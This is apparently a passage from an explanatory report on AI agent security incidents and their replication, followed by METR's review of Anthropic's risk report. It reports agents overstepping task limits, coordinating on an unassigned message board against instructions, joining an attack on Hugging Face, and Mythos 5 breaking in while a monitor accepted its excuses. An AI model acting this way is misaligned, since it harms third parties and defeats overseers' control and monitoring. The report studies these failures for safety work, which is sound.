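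*Replication of Agentic Security Events* reports that, across all the replications, removing the hazard cut the current models' rate of harm from 18–33% of sessions to at most 1%. This is good evidence that the hazards cause the harm in the replications. The researchers couldn't see the companies' logs, so how well this evidence applies to the original incidents depends on how faithful the replications are.

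The overall reproduction rate of 89% combines the main runs with follow-up work. In the main runs, the five current models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%. Follow-up work added another 39, of which 23 came from older or weaker models. The other 16 came from later rounds, after changes such as giving the agent more turns or adding a missing detail of the product. The 89% therefore shows that most of the reports describe mistakes that some model will make, while the 18% to 33% is the better guide to current models.

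The catalogue behind the study includes 30 incidents from AI companies' test environments, and in 21 of these the main cause was an agent going beyond the limits of its task. Replications of incidents with that cause produced harm in 21% to 45% of sessions, depending on the model, and in none of the controls.

The best-known of these incidents involved OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Some that had been given an impossible task found a way to reach agents in other test environments through a shared system. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that nobody had assigned to them, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ROGUE-AI recreated only the first step, in which stuck agents start to coordinate. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of 35 agents that couldn't finish their task asked for help on it, compared with none of 70 when the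 same line listed a read-only site. In another version, 39 of 50 stuck agents posted even though the instructions forbade them to message one another.

Several of these cases, including those of Opus 4.6 and the research model, involved impossible tasks. It might therefore be more useful for overseers to target situations where the agent can't finish within its limits than to target cybersecurity work. They could test agents in such situations in any subject and give them a way to stop. But overseers would be choosing this target after the incidents, and the next failure may have nothing to do with impossible tasks. Opus 4.7, for instance, confused two companies with the same name.

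The study's experiment with warnings fits what Anthropic found in its replays. When a warning after every tool output named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 2% of sessions. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the rate was 83% to 98%. Most of the harm also remained when the note restated a rule or stated the hazard without its consequence. In the replays, Mythos 5 likewise carried on after hints but stopped after a plain statement, and the reminder worked best when it was recent, as a warning after every tool output always is.

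However, a warning like this wouldn't have prevented the break-ins, because a tester who knew that an exercise was connected to the internet would have disconnected it. Stating which systems are in scope and providing a way out are more useful against unknown hazards, because testers can do both without knowing what is wrong.

### METR's review of the risk report

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training.

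If a model can't do catastrophic damage, it won't cause a catastrophe however often it misbehaves, so an argument from limited capability doesn't depend on the failure rate. An argument from alignment training or safeguards has to show that failures are rare or that something will stop them, including in untested situations. The break-ins make that harder to show, because Mythos 5 failed in most runs of the replica and one of the monitors meant to catch such failures accepted its excuses.

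Jurkovic and colleagues found the evidence on this point badly lacking and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reassuring result is weak evidence when it comes from methods that might miss a higher risk. For example, if a method gives a "low risk" result 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high, that result raises the odds of low risk only from even to three to two. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

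METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, although METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions didn't change. For a separate investigation of the break-ins, Anthropic has agreed to give METR much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information.

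The capability argument also has to be made again for every stronger model. In August, Anthropic already had an internal system, called Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Axios reported that the company didn't plan to release it but wasn't slowing development broadly. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and behaviour will change suddenly as models grow. If that happens, a rating based on what earlier models couldn't do might be out of date before anyone noticed.
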